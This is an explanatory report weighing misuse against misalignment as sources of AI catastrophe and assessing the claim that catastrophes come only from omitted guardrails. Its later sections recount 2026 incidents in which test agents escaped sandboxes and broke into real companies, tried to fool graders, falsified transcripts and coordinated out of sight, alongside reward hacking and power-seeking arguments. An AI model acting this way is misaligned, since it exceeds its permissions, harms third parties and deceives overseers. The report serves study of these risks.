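# Misuse or Misalignment as the Larger Source of AI Catastrophe, and the Argument That Blame Lies With Whoever Omits Guardrails

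## The question and its terms

An artificial intelligence (AI) system could cause a catastrophe in two main ways. Someone could use it to do deliberate harm, which researchers call misuse, or the system could pursue aims that its developers and users did not intend, which they call misalignment. Researchers disagree about which is the larger danger. Some people reply that a model built with proper guardrails is safe, so the real cause of any catastrophe is whoever left the guardrails out. This report calls this the omission argument.

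### Misuse, misalignment and guardrails

Misuse is easier to define than misalignment. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence for policymakers, calls it malicious use and defines it as using an AI system to cause harm on purpose. A typical case is a hacker who uses a model to help attack critical infrastructure. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a safety plan from Google DeepMind, adds the condition that the harm must go against the developer's wishes. Without that condition, misuse also covers a government that attacks people with a model it built. The broader definition is better for comparing misuse with misalignment, because a person chose the harm in that case too.

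Misalignment means that an AI system has aims that neither its developers nor its users intended. "Aims" here means only that the system's behaviour steers towards some result. Shah and colleagues give the example of a system whose confident answers pass human checking even though it has, in some sense, the information that they are wrong. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) set out the usual argument for how misalignment could lead to disaster. Power and resources help with almost any goal, so a future system far more capable than people could have a reason to take control away from them, even if its final goal had nothing to do with them. They call this argument credible but not yet established.

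Some harm is neither misuse nor misalignment. An AI agent that runs a power grid may burn out a transmission line because it has no information that the line needs maintenance, and Shah and colleagues class that as a mistake. They use the term structural risk for harm that arises from interactions among many people, organisations and systems, where changing one person's behaviour or one system's controls would not have prevented it. Competition is a common source of structural risk. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, describe how a race between developers creates pressure to release systems before testing them adequately. Researchers dispute where misuse ends and misalignment begins, and many realistic cases mix the two.

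A guardrail is any measure meant to stop an AI system from causing harm. The everyday picture is of a chatbot that refuses to explain how to make a bomb, and such a refusal is indeed a guardrail, one that developers produce through training. But the term also covers measures outside the model:

- software that watches conversations for signs of an attack
- rules that restrict a dangerous ability to vetted customers
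- security that keeps thieves from copying the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves

Work against misalignment also counts as a guardrail. Developers can train a model under better oversight, or they can assume the training failed and limit what the model can access, as a company does with an employee it does not fully trust.

A measure counts as a guardrail because of its purpose, whether or not it works. If only successful measures counted, the claim that no model with guardrails ever causes a catastrophe would be true by definition.

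Catastrophe means harm on the scale of a million deaths or more. Authors set different thresholds, which matters when comparing their estimates. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study of the judgments of 272 AI experts, also counts financial losses above 100 billion US dollars and civilisation-scale damage to things like democracy or privacy. A cyberattack could meet the financial threshold without killing anyone. Grey and Segerie reserve the word for events that affect roughly a tenth of the world's population, some 800 million people, but leave humanity able to recover.

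Bengio and colleagues define a developer as any organisation that designs, builds or adapts AI models or systems, which includes a small firm that retrains someone else's model. A deployer puts a system into use, as a bank does when it runs a customer-service chatbot on a rented model. A user gives the system its instructions. One company can be all three at once, for instance when a laboratory tests its own model in-house.

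The European Union's AI Act defines its terms a little differently. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a "provider" as whoever develops a system or model and puts it on the market under their own name, and a "deployer" as anyone who uses a system under their own authority for more than personal purposes. Many professional users are therefore deployers too. The Act also defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as any use outside the intended purpose that could result from predictable human behaviour. This includes careless use, so the term is much broader than deliberate harm.

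### Whose model it was, and whether anyone wanted the harm

Misuse and misalignment differ in whether a human wanted the harm. The omission argument adds the separate question of whose model caused it. For any one developer, combining the two questions gives four cases.

| | A person wanted the harm | Nobody wanted the harm |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own model | Someone misuses a model that the developer runs | The developer's model does damage that nobody asked for |
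| Someone else's model | Someone misuses a model that another party built, copied or altered | Another party's model does damage that nobody asked for |

A model is the developer's own if the developer built it and still controls it. Harm done with a stolen copy belongs in the bottom row, as does harm done with an open-weight model, whose weights the developer has published so that anyone can download, run and change them. The right-hand column includes mistakes and structural risks as well as misalignment.

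In this example, the developer is OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. In January 2025 Matthew Livelsberger killed himself in a Tesla Cybertruck packed with explosives, which blew up outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. Police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain rounds of ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. Lazzaro (2025), in *Two misuses of popular AI tools spark the question*, notes that the information was available elsewhere and that, according to OpenAI, ChatGPT warned against harmful or illegal activities. So the model had guardrails and the user meant harm, though it is unclear how much the model contributed to his plan.

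In July 2026, during internal tests of hacking ability, OpenAI's models escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the incident as evidence that AI agents can now take dangerous actions "that no human directed".

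OpenAI's competitors provide the matching case for the bottom row. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Meta and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have both said that some of their models hacked real systems during pre-release testing. OpenAI could not have prevented this through anything it did to its own models.

One example of deliberate harm through someone else's model is the underground marketplaces that sell ready-made AI tools to would-be hackers. These tools lower the skill an attack requires, according to the press release for *International AI Safety Report 2026*, carried by AAP. Such a tool belongs in this category unless it secretly runs on OpenAI's service. Open-weight models make the problem worse. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, drawing on the same report, notes that their misuse is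 harder to prevent and trace.

None of these events caused anywhere near a million deaths. They are evidence that each of the four routes can lead to harm, but very weak evidence about which could lead to a catastrophe.

### Three versions of the omission argument

The causal version is that every AI catastrophe requires someone to have omitted a guardrail. On this reasoning, a properly guarded model refuses people who want to do harm, and good training and monitoring keep it from pursuing harmful aims of its own. If a catastrophe happens anyway, the model must have lacked some measure that would have stopped it. People build and release models, so some person or company must have decided to go ahead without that measure. The top row of the grid would therefore be empty for any developer who does the job properly, and every catastrophe would fall in the bottom row.

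The moral version is that the person who left the guardrail out bears the blame, not the technology or the developers who took care. This is a further claim, because a person can cause harm without deserving the blame for it. Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility by obligation, capability and causal influence together when they asked experts who was responsible for AI risks, but a person can have one of these without the others. If a student strips the refusals out of a downloaded model as a hobby and a stranger later uses that model in an attack, the student helped cause the attack, but most people would blame the attacker more.

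The practical version, which is the one that would change policy, holds that one developer's measures affect who is blamed for a catastrophe but not whether it happens. This is true only if the harm that developer prevents happens through another developer's model instead, which is called displacement. The causal and moral versions do not depend on displacement. Someone could accept both and still think a careful developer does good, because each guarded model is one fewer source of harm.

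Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, came close to the causal version in March 2023. In an interview reported in Good Morning America's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says AI will reshape society, acknowledges risks* (2023), he called the technology "a tool that is very much in human control" and said that he worried about "other people who don't put some of the safety limits that we put on". He did not say that only those people could cause a catastrophe, or that OpenAI's own limits were pointless. He also said that the model "waits for someone to give it an input", which is hard to reconcile with what his company reported three years later. A defender of the omission argument can correctly answer that the safeguards were down during the July 2026 tests, but OpenAI had lowered them itself. Anyone who divides the world into careful developers and people who omit guardrails therefore has to count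 OpenAI as both.

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and prominent teacher of AI, holds a view that resembles the moral version but blames somebody else. *The Difference Between "AI Safety" and "Responsible AI"* (Ng, 2025) compares AI to a laptop, which is neither safe nor unsafe until someone uses it. In an essay for Time about SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, Ng argued that no maker of electric motors can guarantee that nobody will build a bomb with one, and that lawmakers should therefore regulate applications instead of the technology. He would excuse the maker of the unguarded motor, whom the omission argument blames. He grants that an aeroplane can be unsafe because of how it is built, however skilled the pilot. People who worry about misalignment think the same is true of AI.

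The idea that AI is only a tool can also lead to stricter conclusions about developers. The philosopher Jan Wasserziehr argues in *Don't blame AI for its mistakes* that people with their own interests build these tools, and that treating AI as a moral agent lets them dodge responsibility. His argument does not exempt developers who installed guardrails.

### The comparison with guns

The omission argument resembles the slogan "guns don't kill people, people kill people", which journalists have used before when writing about AI. Axios' *AI's colossal puppet show* (2023) pairs the slogan with the claim that AI has no goals of its own, and Lazzaro compares the argument over ChatGPT's part in the Las Vegas explosion to the American argument over guns. In *Time to Re-Think a Bad Slogan*, David DeCosse grants that the slogan is partly true, because in a mass shooting a person chooses to use the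 gun and the gun does not do the killing itself, but he replies that nobody claims it does.

The fit is loose, though, because people who use the slogan blame the shooter, while people who make the omission argument blame whoever built the weapon without a safety catch. That is closer to what advocates of gun regulation say. How easy a tool makes the harm also matters, even if the tool is inert. Lazzaro mentions a warning from some leading scientists that generative AI could let people create bioweapons without the knowledge or skill they would otherwise need.

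A bigger difference is that a gun does nothing until someone uses it, while a misaligned AI system could do serious harm without anyone directing it to. The slogan ignores that possibility. Some people expect the difference to matter little. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI is a tool people can and should stay in control of, and that this requires neither drastic policy nor technical breakthroughs. Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave a reason to doubt this view in early 2025. He told Lazzaro that researchers could not predict what generative models would produce or work out why they had produced it, and that the techniques for keeping them safe were "much too limited and brittle".

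### Why the answer matters

If most of the danger comes from people misusing guarded models, developers and governments should put their effort into vetting customers, monitoring requests, and blocking jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's guardrails. If misalignment is the larger danger, they should put their effort into fixing models and containing the ones that nobody has managed to fix, because vetting customers does little about a model that attacks something without any customer asking. If most of the danger comes from models that other people build or alter, a careful developer could police its users and fix or contain its own models, and most of the risk would remain. Reducing it would then take rules that bind every developer.

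Several authors define their categories with this choice in mind. Shah and colleagues separate misuse from misalignment because defences against a hostile person differ from defences against a hostile AI system. Grey and Segerie sort risks by who or what is primarily responsible in order to find where intervention might work. The choice is complicated because progress on one risk can worsen another. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that a model which reliably does what its operators want is also more useful to operators who want something terrible.

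Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also separates "autonomy risks" from misuse for destruction and misuse for seizing power, in a list quoted in Gizmodo's *Anthropic CEO Worries Humanity May Not Be Mature Enough for Advanced AI*. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) calls voluntary measures by companies "a no-brainer". He is warier of government action that binds everyone, because it can destroy economic value and coerce people who doubt the risks and may turn out to be right, although he believes some of it will be necessary. If the practical version of the omission argument is correct, he has these priorities backwards, because voluntary measures would do little more than give a company a clean record, and any real reduction in risk would have to come from binding rules.

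## Where misuse ends and misalignment begins

Almost everyone calls it misuse when a terrorist uses a chatbot to plan an attack, and misalignment when a system deceives careful developers and takes control from them. Carelessness is harder to classify. If a company releases a dangerous system without checking it, someone made a bad decision, but nobody wanted the result. A person who counts such cases as misuse will get a higher total for misuse than a person who doesn't, even if both expect the same disasters.

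Terms differ across published lists of AI risks. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, maintain a database that by March 2026 held 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks. They found authors using the same name for different risks and different names for the same risk. "Privacy", for example, can refer to a model leaking its training data or to freedom from government surveillance. They also sorted the risks by whether a human or an AI system caused them. They classed about 21% as "other" because the framework left the cause unclear or attributed the harm to interaction between people and AI systems.

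### How researchers divide the risks

By 2019, people commonly divided AI risks into misuse and accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, describe misuse as unethical use of AI, most clearly when the user is malicious, and accidents as harm from systems that behave in unintended ways. Misalignment would come under accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that both labels draw attention to the person who misused the technology or the system that failed, which is only the last step before the harm, and away from whatever led up to it.

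Their example is the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators then found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched it off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. More capable engineers might have helped, but the pressure on Uber's engineers was part of the cause.

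Zwetsloot and Dafoe call this a structural perspective. It applies best where changing one person's behaviour would leave the risk about the same. They compare such situations to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off. Structural causes can do damage even when a technology works as designed and nobody abuses it. For example, Europe's interlocking railway timetables may have helped start the First World War by forcing governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, though historians still debate this.

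Dafoe later co-wrote the Google DeepMind plan by Shah and colleagues, which separates misalignment from mistakes by where the reason for the harm lies. If the reason lies in the system or its training, the harm is misalignment, and Shah and colleagues say that the system "knew". They use the word very loosely, to cover any case where researchers could in principle find the reason in the system's internal activity, even if the system could not put it into words. A loan-scoring model that marks down applicants from a minority group is misaligned in this sense, although it has no plan. If the reason lies outside the system, the harm is a mistake. Their example is a chatbot that jokes about death to a user at a funeral, when nothing in its input mentioned the funeral.

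Shah and colleagues expect mistakes to cause severe harm much less often than misuse or misalignment, because ordinary safety engineering already handles them well. They also warn that their four areas overlap and do not cover everything. A misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it steal its own weights, which would be both misuse and misalignment. Their category of structural risks is narrower than the set of cases Zwetsloot and Dafoe view from a structural perspective. They count a harm as structural only if no single change would have prevented it, no human or AI intended it, and it built up slowly enough for people to respond. The Uber crash would probably not qualify, because leaving the automatic braking on could have prevented it.

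Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, sort risks by their source instead:

- malicious use, where people set out to cause harm
- an AI race, where competition pushes companies and countries to deploy unsafe systems
- organisational risks, which are accidents of the kind that happened at Chernobyl
- rogue AIs, which people fail to control

One disaster can easily have several of these sources, and carelessness appears under more than one of them. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss a research team that publishes a model with biological skills in the hope of saving lives. They place this case under malicious use, because someone else could use the model to make weapons. A company that accidentally leaks a model comes under organisational risks.

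*Overview of Transformative AI Misuse Risks*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, defines misuse most broadly, as any existential catastrophe that results from human decisions about deploying AI rather than from AI systems acting against human interests. The definition explicitly includes "reckless deployment without adequate safeguards".

That overview summarises a longer study of disaster scenarios, Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* (2024). In one scenario, many competing companies rush out unreliable products. Medical systems give wrong diagnoses, and trading agents lose money or acquire it illegally. Martin grants that this could be a weak form of misalignment but classifies it as misuse, because existing training methods and proper testing would have been enough to prevent it. Martin does not classify a disaster as misuse if a system clearly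 and directly works against its operators' decisions.

Martin also doubts that this sort of carelessness would kill huge numbers of people by itself. On rough, intuitive scales from 1 to 10, Martin rates the scenario 7 for plausibility and 2 for severity, where a severity of 10 means certain existential catastrophe. So the broad definition counts many more events as misuse, but by Martin's scores this scenario would add little to the catastrophic harm from misuse. The scores are for unreliable systems that do scattered damage, though, and a careless company could also release something much more dangerous.

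*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) classifies harm to whole societies by who is accountable for it. It uses a decision tree, whose yes-or-no questions place each harm in exactly one category. If no single group created the technology, the category is diffusion of responsibility. If one did, the next questions are whether its members expected a major effect on society, expected a substantial risk, and intended harm. The harm falls under "worse than expected" if a company expected its product to be safe, and under "willful indifference" if it anticipated harm and went ahead for profit. Knowing carelessness therefore has its own category, separate from both honest error and attack.

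### Does "accident" excuse negligence?

David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, argued against dividing AI existential risk ("x-risk") into accidents and misuse in a short January 2023 post, *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*. He expects companies to deploy AI recklessly unless regulation stops them, as he would with any technology that can seriously harm outsiders. In his view, calling the result an accident suggests that nobody could have predicted it and lets the developers escape responsibility. He thinks "misuse" is also wrong because it suggests a villain, and almost nobody wants to destroy the world. He believes most people are just selfish enough to accept some risk to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves. He thinks the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, like climate change.

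Several people replied that accidents do carry blame. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, said he associates the word with a painfully obvious risk that nobody mitigated, which is how he thinks people use it for industrial accidents. Rohin Shah, first author of the Google DeepMind plan, pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. He thought "structural" was the word that removed blame, because it suggests that no particular person or company did wrong. Krueger called this a good point but still preferred "structural", because otherwise people may conclude that developers only need to be more careful, and overlook the incentives to be less careful.

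Ordinary usage does not settle whether an "accident" can be someone's fault. Olivier Coutu, another commenter, noted that road-safety specialists are moving away from the word because it suggests that no one is to blame for a crash. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that the official commission on the accident at Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant, blamed plenty of people. Seb Farquhar suggested reconciling the two sides by reading Krueger as describing a category between accident and misuse, in which harm is negligent but unintended.

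Byrnes thought it mattered more whether the people who switched the system on wanted the outcome. He wanted a short name for cases where they did not. In his experience, newcomers who hear that AI might kill everyone assume somebody would have to order it, even after he has corrected them many times. His test does not depend on how careful anyone was, so a grossly negligent developer and a careful but unlucky one get the same label. Krueger objected that a known side effect is not an accident.

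Rob Bensinger, who defended a similar test, applied it to a would-be dictator who builds an AI to seize power but cannot get it to obey. He classified this as an accident, arguing that the dictator's goals do not matter if he is completely unable to achieve them. That classification describes the AI's behavior correctly, since the AI would do much the same for a well-meaning owner. It is less helpful for prevention, because keeping the AI away from the dictator would also have prevented the harm. Bensinger also argued against replacing "accident" with "recklessness". He predicted that researchers would notice they do not feel reckless at work and conclude that the warning was about somebody else.

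Byrnes eventually agreed with Krueger that accident versus misuse is a bad dichotomy for existential risk. His counterexample was a war in which both sides tell their AI systems to win, both systems do as their generals want, and the crossfire kills everyone. Neither system malfunctioned, and neither country had to be a "bad actor". They still disagreed, mostly about emphasis. Byrnes regards cases where the designers' intent is unclear as exceptions that people can usually set aside, and Krueger does not.

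Krueger's complaint about the words is stronger than his claim that most of the risk is structural. He recommends *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a primer that Jess Whittlestone co-wrote, but its argument weakens that claim. The primer argues that if structure is a perspective analysts can take on any risk, it makes no sense to ask what proportion of the risk is structural. An attack with a badly protected model is misuse, and it also has structural causes if competition led the developer to skimp on protection. A better question is how much changing incentives would reduce a particular risk, which Krueger doesn't estimate in his post.

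### Ngo's case for dropping the distinction

Some researchers would stop separating misuse from misalignment. In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk based on his research at OpenAI, Ngo (2024) starts from the shift from tools to agents. He expects people to misuse an agent mainly by telling it to do something harmful on its own. After that instruction, its behaviour may look much like that of an agent that went wrong without one.

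Ngo argues that the technical work overlaps as well. Developers need many of the same tools to monitor for misaligned behaviour as they do to monitor for malicious users. A model that behaves well until it changes course poses a similar problem to one with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that someone planted. In both cases, researchers have to find the input that makes the model behave completely differently. He also compares jailbreaks with secret messages between AI systems, since both are inputs that lead a model to do something bad.

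Ngo thinks misuse and misalignment are too broad as categories to be useful to governments. People usually class biological weapons as misuse because they have terrorists in mind, and that makes open-weight models look dangerous. But militaries have built some of the worst biological weapons. States will have capable AI whether or not anyone publishes it, so someone who mainly fears states might want more open models, because they help defenders. Misalignment varies just as much. A misaligned system on a single server in the Bahamas is a different problem from one that a major military has deployed throughout its forces.

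He proposes replacing the two categories with the "misaligned coalition", a group of humans and AIs that tries to grab power illegitimately. He argues that people defending against such a group usually do not need to know whether the humans or the AIs are in charge.

This is persuasive for detecting and responding to an attack, but less so for preventing one, since vetting customers and fixing models still guard against different dangers. The proposal also leaves out carelessness, because a company that cuts corners on safety is usually not trying to seize power.

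### One disaster under every scheme

In a hypothetical case, a company sells an AI agent that runs water treatment for several hundred cities. A rival is about to launch a similar product, so the managers skip the last two months of safety testing. Once in service, the agent cuts the dose of disinfectant to save money, and contaminated water kills more than a million people. Nobody at the company or among its customers wanted this.

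| Scheme | Label | Reason, or what the label depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Accident with structural causes | The agent behaved in an unintended way, and competition led the managers to skip the tests |
| Shah and colleagues | Misalignment or mistake | Misalignment if training had rewarded savings over safety; a mistake if a broken sensor reported clean water |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Organisational risk, AI race or rogue AI | Which of the causes mattered most |
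| Center on Long-Term Risk | Misuse | Reckless deployment counts, unless the agent clearly defied its operators |
| Critch and Russell | "Worse than expected" or "willful indifference" | Whether the managers expected a substantial risk |
| Slattery and colleagues | Unintentional harm, caused by a human or by an AI system | Whether the skipped tests or the agent's action counts as the cause |
| Krueger | Structural risk | The managers were negligent under competitive pressure, so neither "accident" nor "misuse" fits |
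| Byrnes, replying to Krueger | Accident | The people who switched the agent on did not want the deaths |
| Ngo | None | Nobody tried to grab power |

The skipped tests, the lower dose and the deaths are the same in every row, but some of the labels depend on facts that outsiders might never learn. Investigators would have to examine the agent and its training to tell misalignment from mistake. They would need to know what the managers believed to choose between "worse than expected" and "willful indifference", perhaps from an internal email in which an engineer warned them.

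The case could even become a structural risk in Shah and colleagues' sense. As it stands, one manager who insisted on the tests might have prevented the deaths. But if the rival would have sold the same cities an equally untested agent, and the danger had been building for years as the whole industry cut back on testing, no single person's caution would have been enough.

These choices can reverse which danger counts as larger. In a hypothetical set of 100 catastrophes, 30 are deliberate attacks by people, 30 involve a system acting against its developers despite thorough testing, and 40 resemble the water disaster. If misuse requires a person who wanted the harm, it accounts for 30. If it includes reckless deployment, it accounts for 70. If the reckless deployments go into a separate structural category, misuse and misalignment tie at 30 each. Survey answers can shift in the same way when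 respondents draw the line in different places.

The broad definition also favours the omission argument. If every release without adequate safeguards is misuse, the definition already contains much of what the argument sets out to prove, which is that people who leave out guardrails cause the catastrophes. Restricting misuse to harm that somebody intended avoids this and leaves open how many of the remaining catastrophes a more careful developer could have prevented. But it also puts a negligent company in the same category as a careful but unlucky one, so anyone who uses the narrow definition has to ask separately which precautions the developer took and whether better ones existed.

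## How a developer's own model can cause harm despite guardrails

The omission argument assumes that a model with proper guardrails is safe. Yann LeCun proposed a way to make this true by design in TIME's interview *Yann LeCun*, given while he was Meta's chief AI scientist. He said engineers could hard-wire objectives into a system so that it "cannot produce an output that does not abide by the guardrails". Someone would still have to design the guardrails, but he thought this was easier than people claim because it resembles writing laws. He expected AI to become safe the way airliners did, through decades of careful engineering.

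### What hard-wired objectives would require

Today's chatbots are large language models, which write text piece by piece by predicting what comes next. They refuse dangerous requests because training made refusals likely, and an unusual prompt can make them unlikely again. LeCun wants to build systems that plan instead. LeCun and Manyika (2026), in *Learning Abstractions*, discuss the central component, a world model, which takes the present state of the world and a possible action and predicts the next state. To act, the system searches for a series of actions that should lead to its goal according to the world model. Guardrails become conditions on that search. In simplified form, the system picks the actions that

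minimise C(s₁) + C(s₂) + … + C(sₙ), subject to G(sₜ) ≤ 0 for every step t

where sₜ is the state that the world model predicts after step t, C measures how far that state is from the goal, and G measures harm and rises above zero when the state breaks a guardrail. For example, a kitchen robot would reject any plan that swings a knife within a metre of a child, however much time the plan saved.

This would be a stronger guarantee than any language model offers, but it covers only the states that the system predicts. Several more things would have to be true before it kept anyone safe:

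- G covers every serious harm, including harms that the designers never thought of
- the world model predicts those harms, so that a plan which poisons a river does not pass because the model predicts clean water
- G gives the right answer in strange situations as well as familiar ones
- nobody with access to the code deletes G

Getting guardrails right in strange situations may be the hardest part. Byrnes, in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, examines a 2022 paper in which LeCun proposed an AI design. In this design, a module that training cannot alter computes the system's "discomfort", and the system plans to keep that number low. LeCun suggested that the module could treat human pain as unpleasant and human praise as rewarding, but did not explain how. Byrnes guessed that engineers would have people rate video frames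 for signs of joy and pain, train a network on the ratings and then freeze it. A system with that module could score very well by strapping people into beds on a heroin drip until they thanked it.

Freezing the network would not help, because a planner searches for whatever scores well, including situations where the network's score is wrong. Byrnes may have guessed wrong about the details, but any fixed measure of harm has this problem. Laws work tolerably well on people partly because few people constantly search for loopholes.

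LeCun has since left Meta and now chairs AMI Labs, which promises planning "subject to safety guardrails" in a company description reposted by Conffab. But he told Manyika that the field still needs a few conceptual breakthroughs to reach the kind of intelligence he has in mind. People now use language models, whose guardrails are tendencies from training and any surrounding software and rules. Even if LeCun is right, his proposal does not show that those models are safe.

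### How training can produce the wrong aim

Much of a modern agent's skill comes from reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers want the agent to do the task properly, but a grader can only measure a proxy, such as whether a program passes its tests. An agent can therefore score well without doing the task properly, which researchers call reward hacking. In an example from OpenAI, an agent playing an old boat-racing game kept collecting the same targets instead of finishing the course. A more recent agent, asked to recreate a software package, obtained the original, copied it into its answer and received a high reward.

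A perfect training score does not show what a model has learned to aim for. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that reward adjusts a model's parameters without becoming the model's goal. A coding agent trained on thousands of solvable tasks with good tests might learn to fix the program, to make the tests pass by any means, or to keep going until something reports success. All three goals earn the same score, and they lead to different behaviour only when conditions change, for instance when somebody gives the agent an impossible task.

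### Why a harmless-sounding aim could be dangerous

Even a coding agent that tries too hard to pass its tests is a reason to worry, because power, resources and staying switched on help with almost any goal. Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom developed this idea, which researchers call the instrumental convergence thesis. Byrnes quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version, "you can't fetch the coffee when you're dead", and applies the thesis to LeCun's own design, which counts a low battery as discomfort. If people might refuse to recharge the system, controlling its own power supply would lower its expected discomfort.

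The thesis that an AI might seek control requires only that it have a goal that control would help it achieve. LeCun told TIME that intelligence has no correlation with wanting to take over. Orangutans are clever, but because they are solitary they have no desire to dominate, whereas humans got that desire from evolving in hierarchical groups. This is a good answer to people who think intelligence brings ambition, but the thesis doesn't depend on a desire to dominate.

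The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin made a better objection in 2024, which Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung summarise. He argues that an action promotes a goal only in comparison with some alternative, and he thinks seizing extreme power is generally no better for achieving a goal than seizing a moderate amount. Trying to disempower humanity also has drawbacks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung add in his support that specialised methods often beat general ones. A system whose goal is to prove theorems may do better by working on theorems than by trying to seize power.

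They reply that a system far more capable than people could take over easily and would still gain a lot from doing so. They also expect developers to build systems with open-ended goals, because the incentives are strong. A goal like "maximise pleasure" can use any amount of resources, whereas "have fun tonight" needs few. A system that can do many things at once can also pursue its goal directly while seeking power, just as people look after their health in other ways even though drinking water may be the most important thing they do to stay alive.

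Another objection is that future systems may not pursue any single goal, but may instead act on habits triggered by different situations, as people do when they act without thinking. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that such systems would probably still plan, because planning is useful for many tasks. Even if they didn't plan, training selects useful habits, and grabbing resources is often useful.

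Much of this dispute depends on how difficult and risky a takeover would be for the AI. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's reply is convincing for the vastly superior system they have in mind. But a system that people could still catch and shut down would usually have too much to lose by trying to seize total power. Lesser forms of the same behaviour are much easier and less risky, such as collecting passwords that might be useful later, which OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

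### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. Each task gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent must use to obtain a secret string called a flag. No other method counted under the instructions. Many of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents later discussed with one another.

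*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what followed. The three researchers work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, a safety research group. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

Starting on 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. On 8 July an agent with an impossible task found a way to leave messages that other agents could read. Within hours more than 50 agents were using this improvised message board. By 13 July about 1,200 had joined it and sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had taken part in an attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use.

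Models like these write out their reasoning before they act, and words such as "believed" in accounts of the attack refer to that text. The agents soon worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they believed an automated grader would read their transcripts and disqualify them, so they looked for ways to fool it. They hoped data stored at Hugging Face would contain clues about how the grader worked. Wijk and colleagues had AI tools classify 100 agents that joined the attack at its peak, and 97 showed an interest in the grader. OpenAI's version did not check how an agent had obtained its flag, so the agents could have passed days earlier without the attack.

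The agents organised themselves to a surprising degree. One agent with an unusually large budget sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Others risked failing their own tasks to get information for what they called the collective. Some learned to falsify parts of their own transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts contain falsifications, though all the falsifications Wijk and colleagues found were small trials.

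Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task but continued anyway. One gave the reason "task impossible, peers doing it". A few refused to take part, and one vetoed a plan to email the owner of a dataset because it amounted to manipulating a real person. Wijk and colleagues found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did.

According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and the credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also copied private test data into a public dataset. By 19 July, agents had administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products. It later counted four compromised services in all, according to CRN's *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack*.

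OpenAI had left several guardrails off to measure what the models could do. The agents ran without the standing instructions that ChatGPT's models normally receive, the classifiers that look for dangerous activity, or the automatic reviewer that checks an agent's actions. OpenAI also had not connected these tests to its software that reads models' reasoning for signs of trouble. People also missed warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not realise what was happening.

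The records were so long that the independent investigators, Wijk and colleagues, had to analyse them with GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that carried out the attack. They found errors in its work and could not rule out that it had misled them. They also had no remit to examine the models' training or OpenAI's safeguards, so the evidence on those comes from OpenAI alone.

### Anthropic's three incidents

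OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, covering six runs, in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations. These tests were also hacking exercises with a hidden flag. According to the prompt, the models were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that provided the test environment.

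| Model | Harm to real systems | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Broke into a company that shared its name with the fictional target, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data | Recognised in every run that the system was real, and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, and used stolen credentials to get further into a security company | Wrote that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then concluded that it was in a simulation |
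| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real, and stopped |

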